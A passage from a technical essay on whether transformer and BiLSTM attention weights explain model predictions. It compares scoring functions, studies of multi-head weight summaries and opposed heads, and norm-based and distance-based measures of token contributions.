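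A limit on attention weights that training can't raise matters more. The classifier in *Enhancing Game Review Sentiment Classification on Steam Platform with Attention-Based BiLSTM* (2026) uses the tanh output directly as the score, without multiplying it by a vector w. Its scores lie between −1 and 1, so one word can have at most e², or 7.4, times the weight of another. In a review of 100 words, the largest possible weight is 0.07. The paper presents attention as an aid to interpretation, but a heat map of these weights would look fairly even no matter how much the prediction depended on one word.

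Additive scoring can also express patterns that a dot product with a fixed query can't. Suppose an encoder places positive words at 1, negative words at −1 and neutral words at 0 along a single coordinate. Any linear score puts the neutral words between the other two groups. The additive score tanh(h − 1) − tanh(h + 1), in which the query term supplies the offsets, is −0.96 for both positive and negative words and −1.52 for neutral ones. A real encoder has many coordinates and can learn one that is high for both positive and negative words, as evidently happened with Sun and Lu's embeddings at λ = 10, but a linear score depends on the encoder learning such a coordinate.

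### Conflicting comparisons

Jain and Wallace called their results for the two scoring functions comparable and put the plots online, but did not publish averages for the dot product. Three later studies include both functions. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) compares the weights with the information in the encoder vectors. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) deletes words from the text. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) deals mainly with weights of exactly zero, but it also measures ordinary softmax weights, using additive scoring on a BiLSTM and dot products in a small transformer.

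| Study | Measure | Additive | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and Wallace | agreement with gradients and leave-one-out | "comparable" | "comparable" |
| Wen and colleagues | agreement with information in encoder vectors | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Chrysostomou and Aletras | share of words to delete before the decision changes (lower is better) | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Meister and colleagues | agreement with gradients, IMDB | 0.36 | 0.67 |
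| Meister and colleagues | agreement with leave-one-out, IMDB | 0.31 | 0.20 |

The figures from Meister and colleagues are weak evidence about scoring, because the encoder changes along with the scoring function. They are also mixed, since the dot-product model does better on gradients and worse on leave-one-out. The other two studies varied only the scoring function, and additive scoring did better in both.

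### Information in the encoder vectors

Wen and colleagues asked whether the vectors with the largest weights carry the most information about the model's output. They measured this with mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Their procedure had five steps:

1. In each test text, rank the encoder vectors by attention weight.
2. Pool the top-ranked vectors from all the texts, then the second-ranked ones, and so on down the ranks.
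3. Sort the vectors into 50 to 200 clusters, and group the outputs by predicted class or, in two-class tasks, into five clusters, since mutual information is easier to estimate for categories.
4. For each rank, estimate the mutual information between a vector's cluster and the output.
5. Compare the order of these estimates with the order of the average weights, using a version of Kendall's τ that penalises disagreement near the top more heavily.

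They did this for three encoders (a BiLSTM, a convolutional network that mixes neighbouring words, and a word-by-word network) on 11 datasets. Besides additive and dot-product scoring they tested "deep" scoring, which passes each vector through several layers. Average τ was 0.80 for additive, 0.74 for deep and 0.45 for dot-product scoring. A BiLSTM with additive scoring did best, at 0.92.

Two further experiments on that best combination examined where the agreement comes from. In one, Wen and colleagues kept the trained encoder vectors and retrained the attention layer from scratch. The correlation stayed the same or rose by up to 0.07. In the other, they fixed the attention weights and trained the rest of the model around them, to see whether the encoder would move information to the positions with large weights. It mostly didn't, and the correlation fell by 0.71 on SST, 1.23 on Diabetes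 and 1.70 on the simplest question-answering task. Because τ can't exceed 1, the last two drops mean that the correlation became negative. Wen and colleagues conclude that additive attention learns to find the informative vectors. The evidence for this is good, but they didn't run the same experiments with dot-product attention, which might have given similar results.

There are reasons to be cautious about the gap between 0.80 and 0.45. Seven of the 11 datasets are single-text classification tasks with no query. For these, Wen and colleagues replaced the dot-product formula with a learned linear function of the encoder vector, without a query or a scaling factor. This is a fair substitute for the dot product in other classifiers of this kind, because a learned vector can act as a constant query and training can absorb the scaling factor. But it is very different from a transformer head,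 where every position has its own query. It also means that the comparison is largely between a score with an extra learned layer and a score without one. Deep scoring has such layers too, and it reached 0.74 even though its activation function (ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged) has no upper limit. The extra layers therefore seem to explain the gap better than the ceiling on additive scores does.

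Pooling across texts also makes high correlations easier to reach. Suppose the most informative vector has the largest weight in 60% of texts and the second-largest in the other 40%. The top rank would probably still be more informative overall, giving a perfect τ, even though 40% of the heat maps would highlight the wrong vector. Jain and Wallace computed τ for each text and averaged the results, so their 0.40 on SST can't be compared directly with the 0.92 here.

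The most important limitation, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the analysis stops at the input to the attention layer and does not extend to the words. Their adversarial test shows how much this matters. Following Wiegreffe and Pinter, they trained models to make the same predictions with different weights. On AG News the divergence from the original weights reached 0.664, close to the maximum, but τ fell by only 0.05. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that two heat maps emphasising almost entirely different words can both do well on τ.

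The ranking of the encoders supports the same conclusion. Additive scoring averaged 0.92 with the BiLSTM and 0.88 with the convolutional network, so its overall average of 0.80 implies about 0.60 for the word-by-word network. Encoders that don't mix words do better on tests that concern words, such as Jain and Wallace's gradient test. Here the BiLSTM, which mixes words most, does best, probably because it gathers information into a few vectors that the attention layer can pick out.

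### Deleting words from the text

Chrysostomou and Aletras tested the words themselves, so their results are more relevant to reading a heat map. They trained classifiers on five datasets, pairing each scoring function with each of five encoders. The encoders were two recurrent networks (a BiLSTM and the similar BiGRU), a convolutional network, a network that processed each word separately, and BERT, a transformer pre-trained on large amounts of text. Each model had a single attention layer on top of the encoder, with a learned vector as its query. The two functions usually gave F1 scores within 0.02 of each other.

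One test deleted the word with the largest weight and counted how often the decision changed. Another deleted words in order of weight until the decision changed. The procedure was repeated with the words ranked by weight times gradient, where the gradient is the rate at which the predicted class's output changes with that weight. This ranking also reflects how the encoder vector affects the prediction.

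| | Decisions changed by deleting the top word | Share of words deleted, ranked by weight | Share deleted, ranked by weight × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 8.4% | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Dot product | 5.4% | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Word-by-word encoder | 8.0% | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Convolutional | 9.3% | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| BiLSTM | 6.2% | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| BiGRU | 6.2% | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| BERT | 4.8% | 0.59 | 0.52 |

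The first two rows average over all encoders, and the other five average over both scoring functions. Additive weights do better on every measure, but their ranking is still not very precise, since it requires deleting 44% of a text.

The additive advantage seems to lie in the attention weights, because dot-product models' decisions were slightly easier to change when the same study ranked words by other methods. With leave-one-out rankings, changing a decision required deleting 42% of the text in additive models and 40% in dot-product models, averaged over all 25 combinations of encoder and dataset. With Integrated Gradients, the figures were 35% and 32%.

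It is less certain that this holds for every encoder, because Chrysostomou and Aletras don't break down the plain-weight results by both encoder and scoring function. They do so only for a modified model they propose, which multiplies each word's weighted vector by an extra learned number that depends only on the word, not its context. With words ranked by weight times gradient in that model, BERT required deleting an average of 23% of the text across the datasets with additive scoring and 38% with dot products. For each of the other four encoders, the gap was about two percentage points or less. If the ordinary models behave similarly, the choice of scoring function matters mainly with BERT.

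### Peaked and sparse weights

The scoring function also affects the weights through how far apart it sets the scores. Wen and colleagues noticed that models with low correlations tended to have nearly uniform weights, and they warn against reading much into the order of weights that are almost equal. To see whether larger differences would help, they replaced softmax with Gumbel-Softmax:

$$a_j = \frac{\exp\left((e_j + g_j)/T\right)}{\sum_{m=1}^{n} \exp\left((e_m + g_m)/T\right)}$$

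Here g_j is random noise and T is a temperature set to 0.8, which widens the gaps between scores by 25%. The correlation rose or stayed the same in 85 of 99 models: 31 of 33 with additive scoring, 28 of 33 with deep scoring and 26 of 33 with dot products. This count includes models whose correlation was already close to 1, and it doesn't measure the size of the gains. Training could cancel a constant temperature, just as it can absorb √d_k. The noise may therefore explain more of the improvement than the temperature does, since a model can outweigh the noise only by learning larger gaps between its scores.

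Meister and colleagues went further and used sparsemax, which picks the set of non-negative weights summing to one that lies closest to the scores. It can produce exact zeros. The scores 1, 0 and −1, which softmax turns into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, become 1, 0 and 0. Many researchers had assumed that a heat map with only a few non-zero weights would be easier to interpret. Meister and colleagues computed Kendall's τ between the weights and the gradient, taken either at the words or at the encoder vectors:

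| Model | Weights | Words: IMDB, 20 Newsgroups, SST | Encoder vectors: IMDB, 20 Newsgroups, SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, additive | softmax | 0.36, 0.24, 0.25 | 0.77, 0.78, 0.80 |
| BiLSTM, additive | sparsemax | 0.31, 0.25, 0.45 | 0.98, 0.98, 0.97 |
| Transformer, dot product | softmax | 0.67, 0.54, 0.72 | 0.76, 0.62, 0.89 |
| Transformer, dot product | sparsemax | 0.44, 0.47, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.76, 0.88 |

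For the BiLSTM, sparse weights identify the important encoder vectors almost perfectly. This is partly by construction, because a vector with zero weight adds nothing to the sum. Sparsity brings no such improvement at the level of words. Agreement between the weights and word importance fell in the transformer on all three datasets, while in the BiLSTM it fell on IMDB, barely changed on 20 Newsgroups and rose on SST. When Meister and colleagues used an adjustable version of sparsemax on IMDB, agreement declined as the weights became sparser.

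Meister and colleagues suggest that forcing the weights to be sparse makes the encoder spread information across positions. Some of their evidence is hard to interpret, because they write that importance becomes more evenly distributed over the words as sparsity increases, but the correlations they print are negative, from −0.41 to −0.94, which by their own definitions would mean the opposite. A safer conclusion is that peaked weights make it clearer which vector the model uses, but not which words that vector represents. On SST, they measured how evenly the words of a sentence influence a single BiLSTM vector, on a scale where 1 means equal influence. The average was 0.93 with softmax and 0.91 with sparsemax.

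A large weight can also arise when no word matters much, because softmax uses only the differences between scores. Sun and Lu found the text "is this progress", in which every word had a negative attention score. "Progress", a neutral word in their data, had the least negative score, so it received the largest weight. A heat map would highlight it just as it would a strongly positive or negative word.

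### Encoder or scoring function

When Chrysostomou and Aletras ranked words by attention weight alone, the choice of scoring function and the choice of encoder made a similar difference. Switching from dot-product to additive scoring lowered the share of deleted words by 16 percentage points, and switching from the worst encoder to the best lowered it by 18. When they ranked words by weight times gradient, the scoring function made a difference of 9 points and the encoder 35. The dataset mattered more than either. With ranking by weight alone, the share ranged from 28% on hospital notes to 88% on tweets about drug side effects.

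Evidence for the encoder's effect is also more consistent. Jain and Wallace, Serrano and Smith, and Chrysostomou and Aletras all found, using different tests, that the weights are a better guide with encoders that don't mix words than with recurrent ones. The advantage of additive scoring doesn't appear in Jain and Wallace's results, is largest in a measure that doesn't test the words themselves, and may depend on the encoder. The encoder therefore probably matters more than the scoring function, and additive scoring probably helps only modestly, if at all, in classifiers with a single attention layer.

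None of these studies changed the scoring function inside a transformer while keeping everything else the same. When Chrysostomou and Aletras used additive scoring with BERT, they changed only the layer they had added on top, and BERT's own heads still used scaled dot products.

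## Several heads in one layer: why a token has no single weight

The classifiers in these experiments had one set of attention weights, so a heat map at least had a single number to show for each word. A transformer layer has one set per head. The small version of the language model GPT-2 has twelve heads per layer, so each word has twelve weights in a layer at any one position. A heat map has to use one of these weights or combine them. Either choice loses information, and the algebra of the layer shows how much.

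### The layer output as a sum over heads and tokens

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, rewrite the layer in a form that separates the heads. Because the output matrix W^O has one block of rows per head, multiplying the joined attended representations z(h,i) by it is the same as multiplying each one by its own block and adding up the products:

$$o_i = \left[z_{1,i}, \dots, z_{H,i}\right] W^O = \sum_{h=1}^{H} z_{h,i} \, W^O_h$$

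Each z(h,i) is itself a weighted sum of value vectors x_j W^V_h. Substituting that sum gives

$$o_i = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j=1}^{n} a(h,i,j) \, x_j W^V_h W^O_h = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j=1}^{n} a(h,i,j) \, u(h,j)$$

This sum is exact. An earlier version in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) includes the constant bias vectors that many models add to their values. They can be left out here because each head's weights sum to one, so a bias adds the same vector to the output whatever the weights are. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) derives the same sum for a model that outputs a single number and concludes that multi-head attention amounts to H single-head models added together, each with its own parameters.

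Token j's contribution to position i is the sum of a(h,i,j) u(h,j) over the heads. This sum contains H weights, each multiplying a different vector. The weights also aren't on a common scale. Softmax makes them sum to one within each head, as Cunningham and Muça Cirone point out, so a head that adds almost nothing to the layer's output has the same total weight as one that supplies most of it.

### Equal average weights, different contributions

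Suppose a layer has two heads and the text has two tokens, A and B. At some position, head 1 has weights of 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B, and head 2 has 0.1 on A and 0.9 on B. The projected value vectors have two coordinates. Head 1 projects A to (2, 0) and B to (0, 1), while head 2 projects A to (0, 1) and B to (−1, 0). Multiplying each vector by its weight gives:

| | Token A | Token B | Head output |
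|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.9 × (2, 0) = (1.8, 0) | 0.1 × (0, 1) = (0, 0.1) | (1.8, 0.1) |
| Head 2 | 0.1 × (0, 1) = (0, 0.1) | 0.9 × (−1, 0) = (−0.9, 0) | (−0.9, 0.1) |
| Both heads | (1.8, 0.1) | (−0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.2) |

(That the row totals match the column totals is an accident of the numbers.)

Both tokens have an average weight of 0.5 across the heads, so a heat map of the averages would shade them equally. But A adds 1.8 to the first coordinate, while B subtracts 0.9 from it. If a classifier used the sign of that coordinate to decide, removing A's contribution would change the decision, whereas removing B's would keep it the same and move the coordinate further from zero.

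The averages also don't determine the output. If the two heads swapped weights, so that head 1 had 0.1 on A and head 2 had 0.9, both averages would still be 0.5. But A would add (0.2, 0.9) and B would add (−0.1, 0.9), changing the output from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.1, 1.8).

In the extreme case, a token has a weight of 1 in both heads, but one head projects it to (1, 2) and the other to (−1, −2). The two projections cancel, so the token adds nothing, even though 1 is the highest possible weight. Weights of exactly 1 occur in models that generate text from left to right, because the first position can attend only to itself in every head of every layer.

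Deleting the token from the text could have an effect even though its contribution is zero, because the weight both heads gave it would shift to other tokens, whose vectors might not cancel.

*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) raises the possibility that heads cancel each other out, as an objection to an earlier description of them as running independently. Each head computes its weights and output without the others, but the layer adds up the H outputs before anything else uses them, and the output matrix can make two of them sum to zero.

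### Opposed heads in a trained model

Trained models contain heads that put large weights on the same token but have opposite effects, though in the known cases these effects only partly cancel. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) examines prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which a model can complete by copying "Google" or by recalling "Apple". GPT-2 small copied the false answer in 96% of 10,000 such prompts.

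The researchers measured each head's effect by converting its output at the last position into scores for the two candidate words. In layer 10 (counting from 0), heads 0 and 10 strongly favoured "Google" over "Apple", while head 7 favoured "Apple", as did head 10 in layer 11. All four heads gave large weights to the same token, the word "Google" in the first sentence. The two heads that favoured "Apple" did so mainly by lowering the score of "Google", by 1.13 and 1.05 on average.

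The sum over heads and tokens accounts for this. Let w be the vector that the model uses to compute the final score of "Google". Leaving aside later layers and the last normalisation step, token j changes that score through head h by

$$a(h,i,j) \; u(h,j) \cdot w$$

The weight is never negative, so the sign of its contribution depends on the projected value vector. When u(h,j) · w is negative, a larger weight on "Google" makes the model less likely to write "Google". The researchers confirmed this by multiplying the weight on "Google" by five in only the two heads that favoured "Apple". This raised the share of prompts on which "Apple" beat "Google" from 4% to 50%.

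*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) reports that when the true word replaced the false one, these heads lowered the true word's score instead. They therefore don't seem to respond to falsehood itself.

The evidence for opposed heads is good for GPT-2 small and for the larger Pythia 6.9B, where the original researchers found a similar pattern. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results for both models, although GPT-2 small's top prediction was the true completion for only 5,179 of the 10,000 original prompts, so they had to assemble a cleaner set. In the newer Llama 3.1 8B, they found much less specialisation among heads. One head strongly favoured the false word, and support for the true one was spread over several heads. Opposition between individual heads may therefore be less pronounced in some models,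 but this doesn't make the heads' vectors equal, as a single weight would require.

### When one number is enough

A single number per token is exact under one condition on the heads. Suppose the value and output matrices of every head multiply to the same matrix M, up to a factor c_h:

$$W^V_h W^O_h = c_h M \quad \text{for every head } h$$

Then u(h,j) = c_h x_j M, and the vector x_j M no longer depends on the head, so it can move outside the sum over heads:

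$$o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left( \sum_{h=1}^{H} c_h \, a(h,i,j) \right) x_j M$$

The expression in brackets is one number per token. If all the factors are positive, dividing it by their total gives a weighted average of the H weights. This average is non-negative and sums to one over the tokens, so it behaves like an ordinary attention weight. If the factors are equal, it is the plain mean. If some factors are negative, the expression is still exact, but it isn't an average. The two heads that cancelled each other have factors of 1 and −1, and both give their shared token a weight of 1, so the correct number for that token is 1 − 1 = 0, while the mean of its weights is 1.

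The condition is also necessary if the same formula is to work for all inputs and weights. Suppose that for every token, the sum over heads of a(h,i,j) u(h,j) equals the sum over heads of c_h a(h,i,j), multiplied by some vector m_j. Both sides are linear in the weights, and a token's weight in one head can change while its weights in the other heads stay fixed, so u(h,j) must equal c_h m_j for each head. For this to hold for every x_j, the heads' matrices must be proportional to one another.

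For a particular text, the requirement is also met if all heads happen to have the same weights, a(i,j). The layer then adds a(i,j) times the sum of the token's H projected value vectors. Bibal and colleagues' survey reports some evidence that this is approximately true in places, citing a finding by Clark and colleagues (2019) that heads in the same layer of BERT tend to have similar weights. But the combined vector can still be short or point in an unexpected direction, as when the vectors from heads with large weights on "Google" partly cancel.

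Each head starts from its own random values, and ordinary training doesn't push the heads towards a common matrix M. Sharing M would also waste most of the layer's capacity. With a model width of 512 and eight heads, M, the product of a head's value and output matrices, has a rank of at most 64, so the head's outputs span at most 64 of the 512 dimensions. Heads with different matrices can together span all 512, while heads that shared M would all be confined to the same 64 and would differ only in how they weighted the tokens.

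Some designers accept this restriction to get readable weights. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2019) introduces a model that predicts quantities such as electricity use and shop sales. It gives the same objection to ordinary multi-head attention, that weights alone don't indicate importance when each head has different values. The model's heads therefore have separate queries and keys but share one value matrix, and the layer averages their weights before applying them:

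$$o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left( \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} a(h,i,j) \right) x_j W^V W^O$$

This design makes the mean weight exact. The version for electricity data has four heads and a width of 160, so the attention output spans at most 40 dimensions. The full model still forecast better than all its competitors, with a median-forecast error 7% lower on average than that of the next best. But the model differs from its competitors in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't show how much sharing values hurts accuracy.

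*Spatially-Enhanced Temporal Fusion Transformer* (2025) extends the design to predictions at several locations and again interprets the model through a single averaged matrix.

The shared matrix solves only the problem of combining heads. Value vectors still differ in length and direction between time steps. The 2019 model also runs a recurrent network before its attention layer, so each vector mixes information from several time steps, much as in the BiLSTM classifiers.

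### Means, maxima and chosen heads

Most transformers have no shared value matrix, and people who want one score per token use a summary anyway. Applied to tokens A and B, the common ones give:

| Summary | A | B | Exact if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | all heads share one value-output matrix |
| Maximum over heads | 0.9 | 0.9 | each token contributes only through the head where its weight is largest, and those heads share one matrix |
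| Head 1 alone | 0.9 | 0.1 | the other head adds nothing |
| Head 2 alone | 0.1 | 0.9 | the other head adds nothing |
| Contribution to the output | (1.8, 0.1) | (−0.9, 0.1) | always |

What the mean leaves out has a simple form. Writing ā(i,j) for a token's mean weight, its contribution splits into two parts:

$$\sum_{h} a(h,i,j) \, u(h,j) = \bar{a}(i,j) \sum_{h} u(h,j) \; + \; \sum_{h} \left( a(h,i,j) - \bar{a}(i,j) \right) u(h,j)$$

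The second part is zero if the token has the same weight in every head or the same vector in every head. Otherwise, it depends on whether the token's vectors are longer in the heads where its weights are larger, and on the directions of those vectors. For A, the first part is 0.5 × (2, 1) = (1, 0.5) and the second is (0.8, −0.4), so the second part is not a small correction.

Taking the maximum avoids diluting a large weight in one head with small weights in the others. But it compares numbers from different heads and ignores how many heads had a large weight on the token. It can also rank tokens differently from the mean. If one token has weights of 0.6 and 0.1 and another has 0.4 and 0.4, the first ranks higher by the maximum and the second by the mean. The maxima don't sum to one over the tokens, so they aren't shares of a total.

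Showing a single head avoids combining weights, and the picture is accurate for that head. It misleads readers who take it as an explanation of the whole prediction, because the other heads may add more to the output or counteract the chosen one. Choosing which head to show can also mislead, since a model with 12 layers of 12 heads produces 144 pictures for each text, and a researcher who looks through them will probably find one that highlights sensible words whether or not that head matters.

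Anyone who chooses one layer still has to combine its heads. They also have to assume that the other layers change little of importance, and that a position in the chosen layer still represents the input word at that position.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, measured how much a plain average loses in current language models. They call a piece of the prompt influential if removing it makes the model's answer less probable. Their method, AT2, replaces the plain average over all heads and layers with a sum that has one learned coefficient per head:

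$$s_j = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h} \, A_{\ell h}(j)$$

where A_ℓh(j) is the average weight on token j in head h of layer ℓ while the model writes its answer. To learn the coefficients, they hid random subsets of the prompt's tokens from the model, 32 times for each of 2,000 training examples, and chose the coefficients that best predicted the change in the answer's probability. The coefficients then stay fixed for new texts.

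Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores in two ways. They removed the five highest-scoring pieces and measured how much the answer's probability fell, and they checked how well the scores predicted the effect of removing random pieces. AT2 consistently did better than both the plain average and gradients, and about as well as fitting a separate model for each answer from many removals. The plain average did quite poorly for Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model.

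One of their examples asks for the length of a player's shortest field goal in an American football match. The plain average was highest for a seemingly arbitrary token, but one head in layer 19 had large weights on 27, 21 and 25, the distances of that player's three field goals.

The weights contain useful information about influence that the plain average hides, but to recover it, Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed 64,000 runs of the model with parts of the prompt removed. The coefficients show which heads' weights help predict the effect of a removal, and nobody could have worked this out from the weights alone. Even a score that predicts well is not an exact account of a layer, because a fixed coefficient can't express that the same head may raise the probability of one answer and lower that of another.

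### Attention, gradients and LIME in one multi-head classifier

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, took a mathematical approach. They chose a classifier simple enough to derive exactly what a gradient measures, and approximately what LIME does. It sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and works as follows:

1. The model adds a position signal to each token's embedding.
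2. A single layer of several heads uses scaled dot-product attention. Only one query matters, that of a special token representing the whole text, so each head has one set of weights.
3. A linear layer turns each head's attended representation into a number, and the model averages these numbers. A positive average means a positive review.

There are no further layers, residual connections or feed-forward networks. Let s(h,j) be the amount by which token j's value vector in head h moves that head's number per unit of weight. The model's output is then

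$$f = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j=1}^{n} a(h,j) \, s(h,j)$$

which is the sum over heads and tokens again, reduced to a single coordinate. Lopardo and colleagues considered two attention-based explanations, the mean and the maximum of a(h,j) over the heads. They note that the two can differ a great deal.

Their first theorem gives the gradient with respect to a token's embedding, with the query held fixed. In the notation used here, it is

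$$\nabla_{x_j} f = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} a(h,j) \left[ g_h + \frac{s(h,j) - f_h}{\sqrt{d_k}} \, r_h \right]$$

where f_h is the number that head h produces. The vector g_h is the direction in which changing the embedding raises s(h,j), and r_h is the direction in which it raises the dot product of query and key. The first term therefore covers the effect of changing the token's value, and the second the effect of changing its weight. The second term is zero when the token's s(h,j) equals the head's weighted average, since it then makes no difference to that head whether the token's weight is larger or smaller.

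Every term of the gradient contains a(h,j), and Lopardo and colleagues conclude that this partly explains why gradients correlate with attention. They expect the mean weight to correlate with both the average of the gradient's coordinates and the sum of their absolute values. That conclusion seems too strong for several heads, because each head's weight multiplies its own vector g_h, and these vectors may point in different directions. The gradient is therefore linear in the H separate weights but not in their mean.

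The second theorem concerns the linear model that LIME fits, here to copies of the text in which a placeholder replaces random sets of words. For long texts of distinct words, in a much longer input window and with values that stay within fixed limits, the coefficient of word j is approximately

$$\beta_j \approx \frac{3}{2H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \left[ a(h,j) \, s(h,j) - a^{\circ}(h,j) \, s^{\circ}(h,j) \right]$$

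The symbols with a circle are the same quantities for a text made up entirely of placeholders. LIME thus recovers the word's contribution through all heads, minus what a placeholder would contribute in its place. The factor of 3/2 is the same for every word, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

Both formulas depend on s(h,j), including its sign, but the mean and the maximum do not. In one of Lopardo and colleagues' examples, all the methods marked "questionable" as highly significant, but only LIME and the gradient multiplied by the embedding showed that it counted against the review. Both attention summaries ranked "popular" as the most important word, and no other method did.

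Lopardo and colleagues conclude that LIME and gradients offer more useful insights than attention weights. Their theorems show that the methods measure different things, which is a reason to prefer LIME only if one wants to know what a word contributed to the output, as most readers of a heat map do. Much of the argument also applies to a single head, where s(h,j) can be negative too. With several heads, s(h,j) also changes from head to head, so even a reader who knew all these values couldn't combine them correctly with the mean weight.

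The results for deeper models are much weaker. Lopardo and colleagues trained a classifier with six layers of six heads and compared the mean weights of the first layer with LIME's coefficients for one negative review. The correlation was −0.42, and rose to 0.67 when they ignored the signs of the coefficients. They see this as evidence of a significant relationship, but it comes from a single review. Ignoring the signs also removes the information that the weights lack.

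### What a weight still establishes

The weight a(h,i,j) is still exactly the share of token j's value vector in the average that head h computes at position i, whichever measure of importance we choose. But this is a narrower claim than saying that token j is important, because it concerns one head at one position and leaves open what that head adds to the output and whether other heads cancel it.

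The narrower claim is useful in practice. To choose which two weights to multiply by five in GPT-2 small, the researchers had to know which token the opposed heads drew on. They also had to know what those heads added to the output, because from the weights alone they would have expected the increase to favour "Google".

Small weights also support a firmer conclusion than large ones. A sum of vectors can't be longer than the sum of their lengths, so

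$$\left\lVert \sum_{h} a(h,i,j) \, u(h,j) \right\rVert \;\le\; H \, \bar{a}(i,j) \, \max_h \lVert u(h,j) \rVert$$

If a token has a mean weight of 0.001 over eight heads at some position, and its longest projected value vector has length 2, its contribution to that position has length at most 0.016. A large mean weight doesn't guarantee a large contribution, because the vectors may be short or cancel. Even the upper limit depends on the lengths of the projected value vectors, which a heat map of attention weights doesn't show.

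## From weights to contributions: counting the value vectors

Anyone with access to a model can compute its projected value vectors. Since 2020, several research groups have combined these vectors with the attention weights to measure what each token adds to a layer's output. Their measures differ mainly in how much of the vector they use.

Tokens A and B in the two-head example both have an average weight of 0.5, but A contributes (1.8, 0.1) to the layer's output and B contributes (−0.9, 0.1). The output is their sum, (0.9, 0.2).

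### Weight times length

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* introduced norm-based analysis, which multiplies a token's weight in a head by the length (norm) of its projected value vector. For a whole layer, the measure is the length of the token's combined contribution:

$$\left\lVert \sum_{h} a(h,i,j) \, u(h,j) \right\rVert$$

This is 1.80 for A and 0.91 for B, so A counts about twice as much as B.

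The researchers applied the measure to BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. In the average head, the lengths of the projected value vectors varied by about 22% around their mean. In the most variable head, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

The correction matters most for the special tokens in BERT's input, such as the separator that marks the end of a paragraph. Clark and colleagues (2019) had found that separators receive large weights, yet changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. In a norm-based analysis of more than 34 million separator vectors, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69. A large weight therefore usually multiplied a short vector, which explains why changing the weight had so little effect. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. These results support Clark and colleagues' suggestion that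 a head puts its weight on the separator when it has no useful information to collect.

BERT also reduces the contribution of common words by giving them shorter value vectors. The rarer a word was in the training data, the longer its projected value vectors tended to be (a rank correlation of 0.75), while its attention weights were almost unrelated to its frequency (0.06). A heat map of the weights therefore doesn't show that BERT reduces the contribution of words like "the".

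The same researchers tested the measure on word alignment, the task of matching each word of a translation to its source word. They trained a German-to-English transformer five times and matched each English word to the German word with either the largest weight or the largest product of weight and length. A decoder reads one English word while it predicts the next, so they tried matching the German word to the word being read and to the word being predicted. The table gives the error rate against human alignments, in per cent.

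| English word matched | Layer | Weight | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| the one being read | best layer | 29.8 | 25.0 |
| the one being read | average over layers | 68.5 | 60.4 |
| the one being predicted | best layer | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| the one being predicted | average over layers | 68.4 | 62.9 |

Including vector length improves the results in every case, and the best result beats one conventional alignment tool (28.4) but not another (21.0). But the choice of layer matters much more than the choice of measure. Human alignments are also an imperfect standard, because they show which words translate each other, and other source words may also be useful to a model when it predicts the next word.

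### Distance from the output

The length of 0.91 doesn't show that B pulls the output in the opposite direction from A. In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) argued that a measure has to take direction into account, because the vectors a layer adds up point in widely different directions. They also objected that a few coordinates in these models have very large values, and squaring them to compute a length lets them dominate the result.

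Their measure covers the whole attention block, including the residual connection and the normalisation step. Let y_i be the block's output at position i, and t(i,j) the part of it that comes from token j. Ferrando and colleagues score a token by how close t(i,j) lies to y_i:

$$c(i,j) = \frac{\max\left(0,\; \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - t(i,j) \rVert_1\right)}{\sum_{k} \max\left(0,\; \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - t(i,k) \rVert_1\right)}$$

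The subscript 1 stands for Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate. A token counts as contributing only if its vector is closer to the output than the zero vector is.

Without the residual connection and normalisation, the output in the two-head example has a Manhattan length of 1.1. A is 1.0 away from it and B is 1.9 away, so A gets all the credit and B none. That ranking is right, but B has the same score as a token that added nothing. The measure can also fail when tokens oppose each other strongly. If B had subtracted 1.0 from the first coordinate instead of 0.9, both tokens would be further from the output than a vector of zeros, and the formula would divide zero by zero. The residual connection probably makes such cases rare in practice.

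To compare distance with length, Ferrando and colleagues computed each measure in every layer of BERT, combined the layers in the same way, and deleted the top-ranked words from the text. They used ordinary Euclidean distance so that the choice of norm couldn't explain the result. On the film-review sentences of SST-2, the probability of the predicted class fell by an average of 0.300 with distance and 0.134 with length. On IMDB, it fell by 0.286 and 0.148. Distance also did better on all the other datasets and in two other transformers. Direction may not account for all of the gain, since the distance measure also sets many scores to exactly zero.

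### Weight, length and direction

Cunningham and Muça Cirone use direction in a way that keeps the sign. Their contribution weight is the share of the output that a token supplies, measured along the direction of the output itself. Within a single head, whose projected output is o(h,i), it is

$$\check{c}(h,i,j) = \frac{a(h,i,j) \; u(h,j) \cdot o(h,i)}{\lVert o(h,i) \rVert^2}$$

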